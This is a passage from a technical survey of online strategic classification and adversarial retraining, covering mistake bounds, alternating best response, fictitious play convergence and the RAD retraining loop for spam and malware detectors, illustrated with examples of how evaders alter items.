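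*Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024) shows that halving can err forever when senders adapt. Its example works for any $\Delta$, and the version here has three disguises. Each message carries either no certificate or one from issuer 1, 2 or 3. A sender without a certificate can obtain any one of them, and a sender who has one can drop it but can't swap it for another. Candidate $i$ passes only messages with certificate $i$.

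Now suppose a benign sender arrives without a certificate. No form of message gets more than one of the three votes, so the majority blocks everything. The sender has no reason to change anything, and the filter wrongly blocks the message. Had any one candidate been used alone, the sender would have obtained the right certificate and passed. The mistake therefore counts against none of the candidates, and the filter repeats it every time such a sender appears.

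Letting candidates vote on where senders would end up doesn't help. All three candidates would eventually pass a sender without a certificate, so the resulting filter passes uncertified messages and blocks the rest. Malicious senders then drop their certificates and get through, and the filter gets no information about which certificate they dropped.

### A biased vote

The filter fixes this by passing a form if at least a share $1/(\Delta+2)$ of the surviving candidates would pass it. In the example the threshold is one fifth, so the filter passes all three certificates and blocks uncertified messages. Benign senders get a certificate and pass. Suppose candidate 2 is the perfect one. A malicious message with certificate 1 can get through only once, because that mistake eliminates candidate 1. Likewise, one with certificate 3 can get through only once before candidate 3 is eliminated. The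 filter therefore makes at most two mistakes.

In general, every mistake eliminates at least a share $1/(\Delta+2)$ of the candidates:

- If a malicious item got through, at least that share voted to pass the form it arrived in. All of them were wrong, because a perfect candidate blocks every form that a malicious sender can reach.
- If the filter blocked a benign item, the sender had no form available that would pass. Each of the at most $\Delta+1$ available forms therefore had less than a share $1/(\Delta+2)$ of the votes, which leaves at least that share of candidates who would have blocked them all. Those candidates were wrong too.

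The perfect candidate survives both cases, so the number of mistakes is at most $(\Delta+2)\ln|H|$, or $O(\Delta \ln|H|)$. With a thousand candidates and ten disguises, the bound is 82 mistakes instead of nine.

Extending the certificate example to $\Delta$ issuers also shows that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee $o(\Delta)$ mistakes, meaning a number that grows more slowly than $\Delta$. If the filter passes uncertified messages, an opponent can present a malicious sender who has dropped a certificate. If it blocks everything, the opponent can present a benign sender without a certificate. If it passes only messages with certain certificates, the opponent can present a malicious sender who has one of them. Each mistake rules out at most one candidate, so the opponent can force $\Delta-1$ mistakes.

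If the detector makes only a finite number of mistakes, it converges in a strong sense. It changes only after a mistake, so it eventually stops changing, and from then on nothing malicious gets through. But the bound doesn't limit how long this takes. Evaders may wait years before causing the last mistake, so a long quiet period doesn't prove that the detector has already made it.

These guarantees also assume a perfect candidate, one that makes no mistakes. The two-trait game has none, and Stackelberg regret can be zero there while every attack gets through. When the best candidate makes $\mathrm{OPT}$ mistakes, a weighted version of the biased vote makes at most $e(\Delta+2)(\ln|H| + \mathrm{OPT})$. With ten disguises ($\Delta = 10$) and a best candidate that errs on 1 per cent of items, this bound guarantees only that the defender errs on at most about 33 per cent in the long run. The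 lower bound is $\Delta\cdot\mathrm{OPT}$, so with ten disguises some opponent can force any deterministic defender to make ten times as many mistakes as the best candidate.

The number of disguises is still a crude measure of difficulty. *Strategic Littlestone Dimension* (Ahmadi, Yang and Zhang, 2024) replaces it with an exact one. The paper models the opponent's plan as a tree. Each node is an item to present next, with one branch for the mistake of blocking it when it is benign and one for each form in which it might get through when it is malicious. Every path from top to bottom must be consistent with at least one candidate. The depth of the deepest such tree is the strategic Littlestone dimension, which equals the worst-case number of mistakes made by the best deterministic algorithm for a given set of candidates and disguises. For the three certificates, the dimension is 2.

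The two measures can differ greatly. If senders can turn any item into any other and there are infinitely many forms, $\Delta$ is infinite but the dimension is 1. A detector that passes even one form then passes every sender, so the defender only has to choose between passing everyone and passing no one, and can learn which is right from one mistake.

### Announcing the coin toss

Ahmadi and colleagues find that regret can grow more slowly than $T$ if the defender announces each random draw before the sender responds. If senders know only the odds, some opponent can force regret that grows in proportion to $T$. In the two-trait game, by contrast, randomising helps only if the evader can't see the draw.

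In the certificate example, keeping the filter's random choice secret hurts only benign senders. Suppose the filter accepts one randomly chosen issuer for each message. If it announces the choice, a benign sender without a certificate can get one from that issuer and always pass, while a malicious sender with a bad certificate passes one time in three. If it keeps the choice secret, the malicious sender still passes one time in three, but the benign sender has to guess and fails two times in three. The argument for announcing the choice is much weaker for malware, where benign authors rarely adapt their files to the detector.

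In *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026) reduce the regret with announced draws to order $\sqrt{T\ln|H|}$, the same as without disguises. Their algorithm learns from blocked items, which must be in their original form because senders alter items only to get them passed. It also passes everything in a small share of rounds, so nobody has a reason to disguise anything. For 10,000 items and a thousand candidates, that share is about 2.6 per cent, which might be tolerable for loan applications but hardly for malware. They also prove that randomising doesn't remove the dependence on $\Delta$ in long contests where a perfect candidate exists.

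### When recorded items favour the worse detector

A defender might hope to sidestep all this by running an ordinary no-regret algorithm on stored items. Chen, Liu and Podimata (2019), in *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers*, prove that this can fail, using two spam filters and four kinds of message. Each message is a point in the plane, which its sender can move by at most 0.1. Filter 1 passes a message with features $(x_1,x_2)$ if $x_1+x_2 \ge 1$, and filter 2 passes it if $0.5x_1 - x_2 + 0.25 \ge 0$. Recomputing the example from its coordinates confirms the error rates that the paper gives:

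| | Messages sent while filter 1 is in use | Messages sent while filter 2 is in use |
|---|---|---|
| Filter 1's error rate | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Filter 2's error rate | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Filter 1 is the better filter, with an error rate of 20 per cent against filter 2's 25. But three quarters of all messages are legitimate ones that pass filter 2 unchanged and fall just short of filter 1's threshold. Their senders would make a small change to pass filter 1 if it were in use. They don't make it while filter 2 is in use, so the archive from filter 2 wrongly suggests that filter 1 would block all these messages. The archive from filter 1 makes filter 2 look better than it is, because it contains spam that filter 2 would block as recorded but that spammers would have altered to get past filter 2.

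If the defender uses filter 1 in a share $a$ of rounds, the expected external regret per round is $0.15a$ and the Stackelberg regret is $0.05(1-a)$, so they can't both go to zero. Filter 2 looks better on the stored messages whichever filter is in use, so exponential weights would settle on filter 2, even though always using filter 1 would give zero Stackelberg regret.

Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring a filter on a stored message only when they can infer the outcome. If a sender can move a message by at most $\delta$, every version the sender could have submitted lies within $2\delta$ of the recorded one. A filter that gives the same verdict to everything within that distance would therefore have given this sender that verdict whichever version they submitted.

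### What the guarantees take for granted

The defender has to know which disguises are possible. Podimata (2025), in the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, describes a general assumption that the defender knows senders' gains and costs from altering an item, and lacks only the item's original form. For example, Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification*, guarantee finitely many mistakes and alterations for linear detectors, but only if the defender knows the cost of altering an item and a clear margin separates the unaltered malicious and benign items. Listing too many disguises is fairly safe, since the biased vote still works with a larger $\Delta$, but missing one is worse because, as with trait C, a candidate that looked perfect may not be.

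The theorems also assume that the filter receives the correct label right after each item. An unreported miss eliminates no candidates, so the filter can repeat it. A wrong label can permanently eliminate the perfect candidate, although the weighted version only lowers that candidate's weight.

Finally, the guarantees assume that senders respond to today's detector and don't plan ahead. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) relaxes part of this assumption by letting senders respond to a weighted average of past detectors, in which each detector counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one that replaced it. The worst-case number of mistakes can then grow by a factor of order $1/(1-\gamma)$, because even a defender who has found the perfect detector keeps making mistakes until senders forget the earlier ones. The paper's algorithm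 therefore waits for several mistakes before each update (12 when $\gamma = 0.9$).

Even when the detector is fully visible to senders, they can do harm by altering items that it will block anyway, because the defender can then no longer infer the original form. Shao and colleagues show that this can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by roughly the number of original forms that can be altered to look the same. Senders gain nothing immediate from this, but they have a reason to do it if they expect the defender to retrain on blocked items.

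## Retraining on the latest evasions alone

The defenders in the previous two sections keep some record of the past, such as running totals of losses or a list of candidates not yet eliminated. Latest-only retraining keeps no such record, and each side simply plays a best response to the other's latest move. If $L(h,a)$ is the loss of detector $h$ when evaders use attacks $a$, the two steps are

$$a_t = \arg\max_a L(h_t,a), \qquad h_{t+1} = \arg\min_h L(h,a_t).$$

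Game theorists call this alternating best response. Real defenders only approximate the second step, since they train on a sample of the attacks.

This process can come to rest only at a Nash equilibrium in which neither side randomises, as *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (2017) points out. The two-trait game has no such equilibrium, so the process never stops. If each side answers the other's previous move, it goes through four rounds and starts again:

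| Round | Detector checks | Evader disguises | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | missed |
| 2 | B | A | caught |
| 3 | B | B | missed |
| 4 | A | B | caught |

Over the cycle, the detector misses half the items, which is the value of the game, but the duality gap is at its maximum of 1 in every round. If the evader moves after seeing the detector, rounds 2 and 4 do not occur, which leaves the permanent evasion described earlier. If the defender moves last, rounds 1 and 3 do not occur, and the detector catches everything.

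*Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (2026) reports that alternating best responses frequently cycle forever in two-player games with random payoffs, including zero-sum games. The process can fail to settle even when a fixed equilibrium exists, as it does in one simple detection game.

### The linear robustness game

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, analyse adversarial training, a standard way to make classifiers harder to fool. The trainer alters the training examples to fool the current model, updates the model to classify the altered examples correctly, and repeats. If each update runs to completion, this is the same as retraining on the latest evasions alone.

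In their game, an item has a label $y$ (here $+1$ for malicious and $-1$ for benign) and several numerical features. Feature $i$ averages $\mu_i$ among malicious items and $-\mu_i$ among benign ones, and the features are independent within each class. The detector gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features, and flags the item if the total is positive. Its weights $w$ minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,1-y\,w^\top x)\big] + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

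The first term penalises items that fall on the wrong side of the boundary or only just on the right side, and the second penalises large weights. The evader can shift every feature of every item, including benign ones, by up to $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget, and tries to maximise the detector's loss.

Feature $i$ is robust if $|\mu_i| > \varepsilon$ and non-robust otherwise. The most damaging shift of feature $i$ against a linear detector is $-y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$, which is the same for every item in a class. The evader therefore moves each whole class towards the other side of the decision boundary. For a non-robust feature, the budget $\varepsilon$ is large enough to move the class average to zero or past it.

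Take a single feature with $\mu = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, and suppose for simplicity that every item sits exactly at its class average. A detector trained on unaltered items learns a positive weight, because high values indicate malice. The evader lowers the malicious items by 0.5, so that their average is now $-0.3$, and raises the benign ones to $+0.3$. In the new training data, low values indicate malice, so the next detector learns a negative weight. The evader reverses the shift, which puts the malicious items at $0.7$, and the detector after that has a positive weight again. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the numbers are:

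| Round | Detector's weight | Malicious items after the shift | Their score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | −0.3 | −1.50 |
| 2 | −3.33 | 0.7 | −2.33 |
| 3 | 1.43 | −0.3 | −0.43 |
| 4 | −3.33 | 0.7 | −2.33 |

The score is negative every time, so every malicious item passes, and from round 2 on the same two detectors alternate forever. If the feature is robust, with $\mu = 0.8$, the evader can only lower the malicious items to $0.3$, so the retrained detector keeps a positive weight. The evader then repeats the same shift, and nothing changes after the first retraining.

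In general, if a non-robust feature has a nonzero weight in one round, its weight in the next is either zero or of the opposite sign (Theorem 1 of the paper). The proof follows the same reasoning as the example. After the shift, the feature's average over malicious examples has the opposite sign from the old weight, and with independent features the best-fitting weight is either zero or has the same sign as that average.

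### When the weights never settle

The rule alone doesn't prevent convergence, because the weights could shrink towards zero as they flip. Balcan and colleagues therefore look for data on which the detector keeps relying on non-robust features. One feature in their example equals the true label with probability $p$ and its opposite otherwise. The others are many weak clues, each with an average between 0 and $\varepsilon/2$ and a standard deviation of at most $\sigma$. Write $m$ for the square root of the sum of the squared averages of these weak clues. For $\sigma \ge 1$, the detector gives them some weight in every round if

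$$p < 1 - \frac12\left(\frac{\sigma}{m} + \frac{\lambda}{2m^2}\right) - \frac12\sqrt{\frac{2}{\lambda}}\,\sigma.$$

The weights never converge if there are enough non-robust features and $\lambda$ is large enough (Theorem 3). Adding non-robust features makes $m$ larger, so together they are more informative than the one robust feature. A large $\lambda$ favours many small weights over a single large one.

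The theorem's requirements are quite demanding. With $\mu = 0.2$, $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $\sigma = 1$ and $\lambda = 20$, it takes about 10,000 weak clues to cover a good feature that is right 80 per cent of the time. Even then, the theorem proves that the detector keeps moving but guarantees the weak clues only about 0.005 per cent of the total squared weight, so the movement may be small.

### The equilibrium that retraining misses

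This game has a Nash equilibrium without randomisation. The evader shifts robust features by the full $\varepsilon$, but shifts each non-robust feature only by $\mu_i$, just enough to bring both class averages to zero. In the example, this means lowering malicious items by 0.2 instead of 0.5. The feature then carries no information that a linear detector can use, so the detector gives it no weight. Since the detector ignores the feature, the evader gains nothing by shifting it differently. Balcan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium has the same detector, which puts zero weight on all non-robust features.

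Alternating best response misses this equilibrium because the evader overshoots. Whenever the weight is not zero, the best attack is the full shift, which leaves a reversed signal for the next detector to learn. Starting at the equilibrium detector doesn't help either. If the evader leaves an ignored feature alone, as the paper's formula implies, the next round's data have the original difference of 0.2 against $-0.2$, and the detector starts using the feature again.

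The paper's alternative is to minimise the worst-case loss directly. For a linear detector, the formula for the worst shift can go straight into the training objective:

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,1-y\,w^\top x+\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1)\big] + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Each unit of weight on a feature now gains at most $|\mu_i|$ on average and costs $\varepsilon$. In the example it would gain 0.2 and cost 0.5, so the detector leaves the feature out. The defender is in effect making a Stackelberg commitment.

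Balcan and colleagues compared the two methods on artificial data with 2,000 weak clues and one good feature that was right 70 per cent of the time. They measured robust accuracy, the share of test items that a detector classifies correctly whatever the evader does within the budget. The detector from alternating training had 100 per cent accuracy on unaltered items and zero robust accuracy. The worst-case method scored 70 per cent on both, so it was more robust but 30 points less accurate on unaltered items. The weights also fluctuated more from round to round under alternating training. The theorem doesn't cover this experiment, because the right-hand side of the full condition is negative at the $\lambda$ of 0.01 used there. The instability therefore seems to extend beyond the cases the theorem covers.

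They also trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from ones, with an attack budget of about a quarter of the brightness range. After ten rounds of five small gradient steps each, robust accuracy was about 80 per cent with the worst-case method and 20 per cent with alternating training. With one step per round, the two methods did about equally well, but robust accuracy under alternating training fell by about 10 points with two steps and almost 20 with three. Fitting the latest attacks more thoroughly made the classifier worse, though gradual updates also have problems.

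Deep networks have no such formula for the worst shift, but they can fail in a similar way to the linear detector when it treats the evader's shift as a sign of malice. When image networks are trained on attacks computed in a single step, their accuracy against stronger attacks can suddenly fall to zero. He, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, attribute this to the network learning to recognise the perturbation itself.

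### Evaders and data in security

Security data differ from this game in ways that mostly favour the defender. Benign files and emails don't usually move when evaders do. Suppose the benign items in the one-feature example stay at $-\mu$, and the detector can place its threshold anywhere. A full shift then reverses the detector only if it carries the malicious items past the benign ones, which requires $\varepsilon > 2\mu$. With $\mu = 0.3$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the feature would flip forever in the original game. Here the malicious items reach only $-0.2$ while the benign ones stay at $-0.3$, so a threshold at $-0.25$ separates them and retraining settles there.

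Real evaders also tend to stop once they pass, whereas the evader in the linear game uses the full budget even when this doesn't change the verdict. Suppose $\mu = 0.2$ again, with benign items fixed at $-0.2$ and a detector that flags everything above 0. The evader moves malicious items to just below 0. A defender who sets each new threshold halfway between the two groups puts it at about $-0.1$, then $-0.15$, then $-0.175$ in successive rounds. The detector never flips, but its threshold converges to the position of the benign items, and every malicious item gets through along the way. In practice the defender would have to stop earlier, when false alarms became intolerable.

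With two features, cycles can return even if evaders move no further than necessary. *The Strategic Perceptron* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with the perceptron, an algorithm that corrects its weights after each mistake. Each correction uses only the latest item, but the old weights carry over, so this isn't quite latest-only retraining. Senders can move an item by up to 0.5. A benign item sits at $(0,-1)$ and a malicious one at $(-0.5,-1)$, and the current filter passes anything whose first feature is at least 0. The malicious item moves to $(0,-1)$, where the benign one is, and passes. The perceptron responds by switching to a filter that the benign item can't pass even by moving, then switches back after the resulting false alarm. It errs on every item from then on, although a filter with weights $(1, 0.5)$ would classify both correctly. Ahmadi and colleagues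 make the number of mistakes finite again by training on an estimate of where each item was before its sender moved it.

In practice, evaders can also change less than a model with unlimited alterations assumes. In *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025) start from a spam message warning that the reader's account "has been compromised". Changing that phrase to "is in danger" got the message past a simple filter and kept its meaning. A string of random letters did even better against the filter, but no spammer would send it. Benfield and colleagues therefore limit how far the simulated evader can move from the original message. They also include in the detector's training loss a fixed set of ordinary emails that the evader can't change.

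Evaders can barely change some features. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) looked for features of malicious PDF files that an evader can't change without breaking the malware. They found 8 among the 6,087 features of one detector. These would have a budget of zero in the linear game, which makes even a weak clue robust. A detector that used only these 8 withstood an automated evasion tool on all 100 test files, compared with 16 for the original. It was much less useful on ordinary files, missing 11 per cent of malware at a false-alarm rate of 4 per cent.

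Even conserved features can fail, because a detector can use only what its software extracts from the file. Tong and colleagues rewrote the names of key PDF elements as hexadecimal codes. The malware still worked, but another detector's software couldn't read the codes, and the version of that detector that relied on conserved features alone detected none of the rewritten files.

Bagunu (2026), in *No Convergence in Learned Eavesdropping-Detection Dynamics for BB84 Quantum Key Distribution*, simulated alternating best response in a method for sharing secret keys. Eavesdropping raises the error rate on the line, so the detector learned at what error rate to abort, while the eavesdropper learned when to intercept. Each trained in turn against a frozen opponent. Half of the detector's training episodes had no eavesdropping, and it was penalised for aborting them. At 3 per cent background noise,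 the detection rate had a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points over the first ten rounds and about the same over the next ten.

Much of this movement may not be a reaction to the opponent. When Bagunu retrained the eavesdropper five times against the same frozen detector, detection rates had a standard deviation of 8 to 39 points, depending on the learning rule and the noise. There was some sign of a real back-and-forth at 3 per cent noise, where the correlation between successive rounds was about $-0.3$, against about $-0.05$ expected by chance. There was none at 1 per cent noise. The contest did not settle, but the evidence for a cycle is weaker than the size of the swings suggests.

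Tests on malware archives show how much accuracy latest-only retraining loses when nobody is exploiting it. In *MADAR*, Rahman, Coull and colleagues (2025) updated one neural network month by month on Windows files from 2018 and another year by year on Android apps from 2008 to 2016. They tested each network on all the periods it had been through so far. Training on only the newest data gave an average accuracy of 93.1 per cent on Windows and 94.4 per cent on Android, against 96.4 and 97.3 per cent when they kept everything. Discarding old data roughly doubled the error rate, which is far from the total failure in the linear game. One likely reason is that old malware keeps circulating, so the newest data still contain some of it. Of the 913 malware families in the January files, 551 appeared again in February. The networks also started each update from their previous weights instead of from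 scratch.

These averages probably understate the danger from an evader who knows how the defender retrains. Rahman and colleagues describe a "retrograde malware attack", in which attackers need no new disguise because they reuse old malware that an earlier detector caught but the retrained one misses.

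## Retraining on every evasion seen so far

Cumulative retraining removes the easiest way to exploit latest-only retraining, because an old disguise that comes back is still in the training data. Game theorists have studied an idealised version of this contest, called fictitious play, since George Brown proposed it around 1950. In each round, both sides play a best response to everything the other side has done so far:

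$$h_{t+1} = \arg\min_h \sum_{s=1}^{t} L(h,a_s), \qquad a_{t+1} = \arg\max_a \sum_{s=1}^{t} L(h_s,a).$$

The first half is cumulative retraining, provided that the defender stores caught attacks as well as missed ones and weights them equally. The second half makes a stronger assumption, that evaders pick the disguise that would have worked best against all past detectors combined. That might describe malware authors whose targets run many versions of the same antivirus program, but it hardly describes a spammer who only has to beat today's filter.

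In the two-trait game, the detector checks whichever trait the evader has disguised less often so far, and the evader disguises whichever trait the detector has checked more often. The table below shows the first 45 rounds if both sides start with trait A and choose A in a tie. The last two columns give the position at the end of each block of rounds.

| Rounds | Detector checks | Evader disguises | Result | Share of rounds so far with A checked | Duality gap of the averages |
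|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | missed | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2–3 | B | A | caught | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 4–6 | B | B | missed | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 7–10 | A | B | caught | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 11–15 | A | A | missed | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| 16–21 | B | A | caught | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| 22–28 | B | B | missed | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| 29–36 | A | B | caught | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 37–45 | A | A | missed | 0.60 | 0.11 |

The averages approach half and half, but the deployed detector keeps switching between checks. Successive runs of the same check last 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17 rounds, and so on, because a longer history takes longer to outweigh. With daily rounds, the run that starts on day 326 lasts 53 days, and the detector catches everything for the first 26 and misses everything for the other 27. A defender who had instead kept all 325 earlier detectors and drawn one at random for each item would have checked A 54 per cent of the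 time, so neither disguise would have got through more than 54 per cent of the time.

If evaders respond to the current detector instead of the whole record, cumulative retraining does no better in this game than latest-only retraining. Each new evasion makes the detector switch, so it again alternates between A and B and misses everything.

### How fast the averages settle

In fictitious play, each side deploys the choice with the best record so far, a rule that can fail badly against some opponents, as the section on regret described. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019), in *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices*, point out that the standard argument from vanishing regret to equilibrium therefore doesn't apply, and that any proof of convergence has to use the fact that the opponent follows the same rule.

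Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, first proved that the duality gap of the averages goes to zero in every zero-sum game with finitely many moves. But *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) shows that in some games with many equilibria, the averages never settle on a single one, no matter how the players break ties.

Robinson's argument removes one move at a time from the game, and following it step by step gives a bound on the rate of convergence. With $m$ moves on one side and $n$ on the other, the gap after $t$ rounds is at most of order $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$. This bound is $t^{-1/2}$ for the two-trait game and $t^{-1/18}$ for ten detectors against ten disguises. If the constant in front were 1, the second bound would take $10^{18}$ rounds to fall to 0.1.

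Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate is $t^{-1/2}$ for games of any size. This was plausible because no-regret algorithms typically achieve that rate and a continuous-time version of fictitious play does even better. Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, disproved the version of the conjecture in which an opponent breaks every tie. Their game extends the two-trait game to $n$ traits, and its gap can shrink as slowly as $t^{-1/n}$. They construct the slow sequence for three traits by repeatedly running slow two-trait sequences inside it, and continue in the same way for larger $n$.

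Two candidate detectors tie when they have the same total loss on the stored attacks. Training software usually breaks such ties by a fixed rule, and Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono prove that a fixed order of preference restores the $t^{-1/2}$ rate in the $n$-trait game, even if some traits are worth more to the evader. In their proof, play alternates between blocks of misses and blocks of catches, as in the table. The gap multiplied by $t$ grows by at most a constant over each pair of blocks, and the length of each pair is roughly proportional to that product. After $s$ pairs, the product is of order $s$ and the number of rounds $t$ is of order $s^2$, so the gap is of order $1/s$, or $t^{-1/2}$.

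That left open whether Karlin was right about all games when nobody manipulates the ties. Wang (2025) showed in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* that he was not, using a 10-by-10 game in which ties occur only in the first step and the gap shrinks as $t^{-1/3}$. The game links three copies of rock-paper-scissors so that play in one copy cancels progress in another. In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) constructed a game for every whole number $k \ge 2$, with $(k+1)^2-5$ moves per side and a gap of order $t^{-1/k}$. After a prescribed first move, each side has exactly one best response in every round. They developed the proof with help from ChatGPT and Gemini and checked it in Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

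### Sending play back to an earlier phase

The construction starts from ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where both sides make the same moves, repeating each in ever longer runs. One pass through the three moves is a phase. The height is the total that the best single move would have earned against all past play, so the duality gap after $t$ rounds is twice the height divided by $t$. Phase $q$ lasts about $9q$ rounds and raises the height by 1. After $q$ phases, the height is of order $q$ and $t$ is of order $q^2$, so the gap is of order $t^{-1/2}$.

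The phases get longer as play goes on, so the height rises more and more slowly. The enlarged game slows convergence by repeatedly sending play back to shorter phases. After phases $q$ to $2q-1$, an added move becomes the best response for one round, followed by a series of reset moves. The payoffs of the reset moves restore the differences between the scores of rock, paper and scissors to what they should be at the start of phase $q+1$, but leave the height unchanged. Both sides still remember all past play, but a best response depends only on the differences between scores, so they go through phase $q+1$ and the phases after it again.

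Each such bundle takes on the order of $q^2$ rounds and raises the height by about $q$. After $q$ bundles, the height is of order $q^2$ and the number of rounds is of order $q^3$, so the gap shrinks as $t^{-1/3}$. Repeating the step from the enlarged game gives $t^{-1/4}$, and so on.

If the constant in front is 1, reaching a gap of 0.1 takes $10^k$ rounds:

| Rate | Moves per side in the construction | Rounds to a gap of 0.1 | Time at one round a day |
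|---|---|---|---|
| $t^{-1/2}$ | 4 | 100 | about 3 months |
| $t^{-1/3}$ | 11 | 1,000 | under 3 years |
| $t^{-1/4}$ | 20 | 10,000 | 27 years |
| $t^{-1/5}$ | 31 | 100,000 | 274 years |

With one retraining a month, even the fastest of these rates takes more than eight years.

The constants in the published games are far below 1, though. With payoffs scaled to lie between −1 and 1, Abernethy and colleagues put the constant at about $3\times10^{-11}$ for $k=3$ and $10^{-316}$ for $k=5$. The scaled $k=3$ game reaches a gap of 0.1 in about 20 rounds, and its slow rate takes over only when the gap is far too small to matter. These games rule out a general guarantee of the form $t^{-1/2}$, or of any fixed power of $t$, but they are a poor guide to how long a typical contest takes. In preliminary simulations of games with random payoffs, Daskalakis and Pan saw the rate Karlin expected. In the two-trait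 run above, the gap stays at or below 0.1 from round 60 on.

Robinson's theorem doesn't cover general-sum games, which include most real detection problems. In 1964, Lloyd Shapley found a game with three moves per side in which fictitious play fails to converge. Markakis and Santorinaios note in the literature review of *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) that fictitious play can fail even with two moves per side if the players break ties badly.

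Markakis and Santorinaios also propose a faster variant for zero-sum games. Ordinary fictitious play gives the newest best response a weight of $1/(t+1)$ in the average, however useful it is. Their variant uses the weight that minimizes the duality gap, with a small lower limit on the weight so the process doesn't get stuck. Its gap shrinks as $1/t$, with a constant that depends on the game. Choosing that weight requires knowing both sides' averages and updating them together, which a team could do when simulating both sides before deployment but not when defending against real evaders.

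### A retraining loop that stops

Fictitious play goes on forever, while a defender who simulates the evader would like to know when to stop. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, gave cumulative retraining a stopping rule and a guarantee. Their algorithm, RAD, works with any learning method and any simulated evader that returns one altered version of a malicious item for a given detector. It has four steps:

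1. Train a detector on the original data plus all stored evasions.
2. Run the simulated evader on every original malicious item.
3. Store each altered item that is not already in the store for that original.
4. Stop if nothing was new, and otherwise go back to step 1.

If the evader can produce only finitely many altered items, the loop has to end, because every pass except the last adds at least one new altered item. In the experiments, the loop took between 5 and 20 passes. Continuous features allow infinitely many alterations, so the loop might not end, and a defender may need to limit the number of passes.

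The guarantee concerns adversarial risk, the detector's loss after the evader has responded to it. For a detector with parameters $\beta$, write $O(\beta,x)$ for the evader's altered version of item $x$. Then

$$L_A(\beta) = \sum_{\text{benign } x} \ell(\beta,x) + \sum_{\text{malicious } x} \ell\big(\beta,O(\beta,x)\big) + \text{penalty}(\beta),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one item and the penalty discourages large weights. Minimising $L_A$ directly is hard, because changing $\beta$ also changes the attacks. RAD minimises an ordinary training loss $L_N$ instead, in which the second sum runs over the original malicious items and every stored evasion.

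Let $\bar\beta$ be the detector that RAD trains in its final pass. Since that pass found nothing new, the evader's response to $\bar\beta$ is already in the store for every malicious item. $L_N(\bar\beta)$ therefore contains every term of $L_A(\bar\beta)$, plus the losses on other stored items, which cannot be negative. Hence

$$\min_\beta L_A(\beta) \;\le\; L_A(\bar\beta) \;\le\; L_N(\bar\beta).$$

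The second inequality is the useful one for a defender, because it means that a final detector that fits its stored evasions well also withstands the simulated evader on the training items. When the fit is poor, the bound is large and guarantees little.

The proof assumes that the simulated evader finds the best alteration. For many models, finding it exactly is computationally intractable, and real evaders may find better alterations than the simulated evader does. Li and colleagues therefore use a search that changes one feature at a time, restart it from random points, and add an allowance to the bound for the chance that it misses the best alteration. With 1,000 malicious items and a 1 per cent chance of failure on each, the allowance is about 19 missed items at 95 per cent confidence. The allowance does not cover alterations that the simulation leaves out.

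### No new evasions, and no protection

RAD's stopping rule can be satisfied while the detector misses every attack. This can happen in the two-trait game with a single malicious item. The first detector checks A, so the evader disguises A, producing an item that is not yet in the store. The second detector checks B, and the evader disguises B, which also produces a new item. Whichever trait the third detector checks, it misses one of the two stored evasions. If it checks A, the evader disguises A again. The store already holds that item, so RAD stops after three passes with an evasion rate of 100 per cent.

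The theorem still holds, because the final detector's training loss includes the item it misses. A defender should therefore count the stored evasions the final detector misclassifies before drawing any conclusion from the absence of new ones. The same check would apply to the malware contest of Jurečková and colleagues, which used a similar stopping rule.

The two-trait example also shows why old samples need to keep their full weight. Li and colleagues warn that the guarantee no longer holds if a defender removes stored evasions, or gives them less weight, to keep malicious items from becoming too common in the training data. Suppose the older evasion, with A disguised, counts only a tenth as much as the newer one. The third detector then checks A, and its training loss is 0.1 instead of 1, although the evader can get every item through by disguising A. The training loss no longer bounds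 the adversarial risk, so the defender loses the loop's only warning sign.

Discarding old samples also keeps the averages in fictitious play from settling. If both sides in the two-trait game look back over only the last three rounds, the detector soon starts to cycle, catching everything for two rounds and then missing everything for two. The duality gap of the three-round averages stays at two thirds, whereas it falls towards zero when both sides keep the full record. Averages over the whole contest still approach an even split between the two traits, but a defender who discards old detectors along with old samples can't deploy that mix. Sometimes all three remaining detectors check the same trait, and picking one at random is then no better than using the latest.

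### Spam, digits and human evaders

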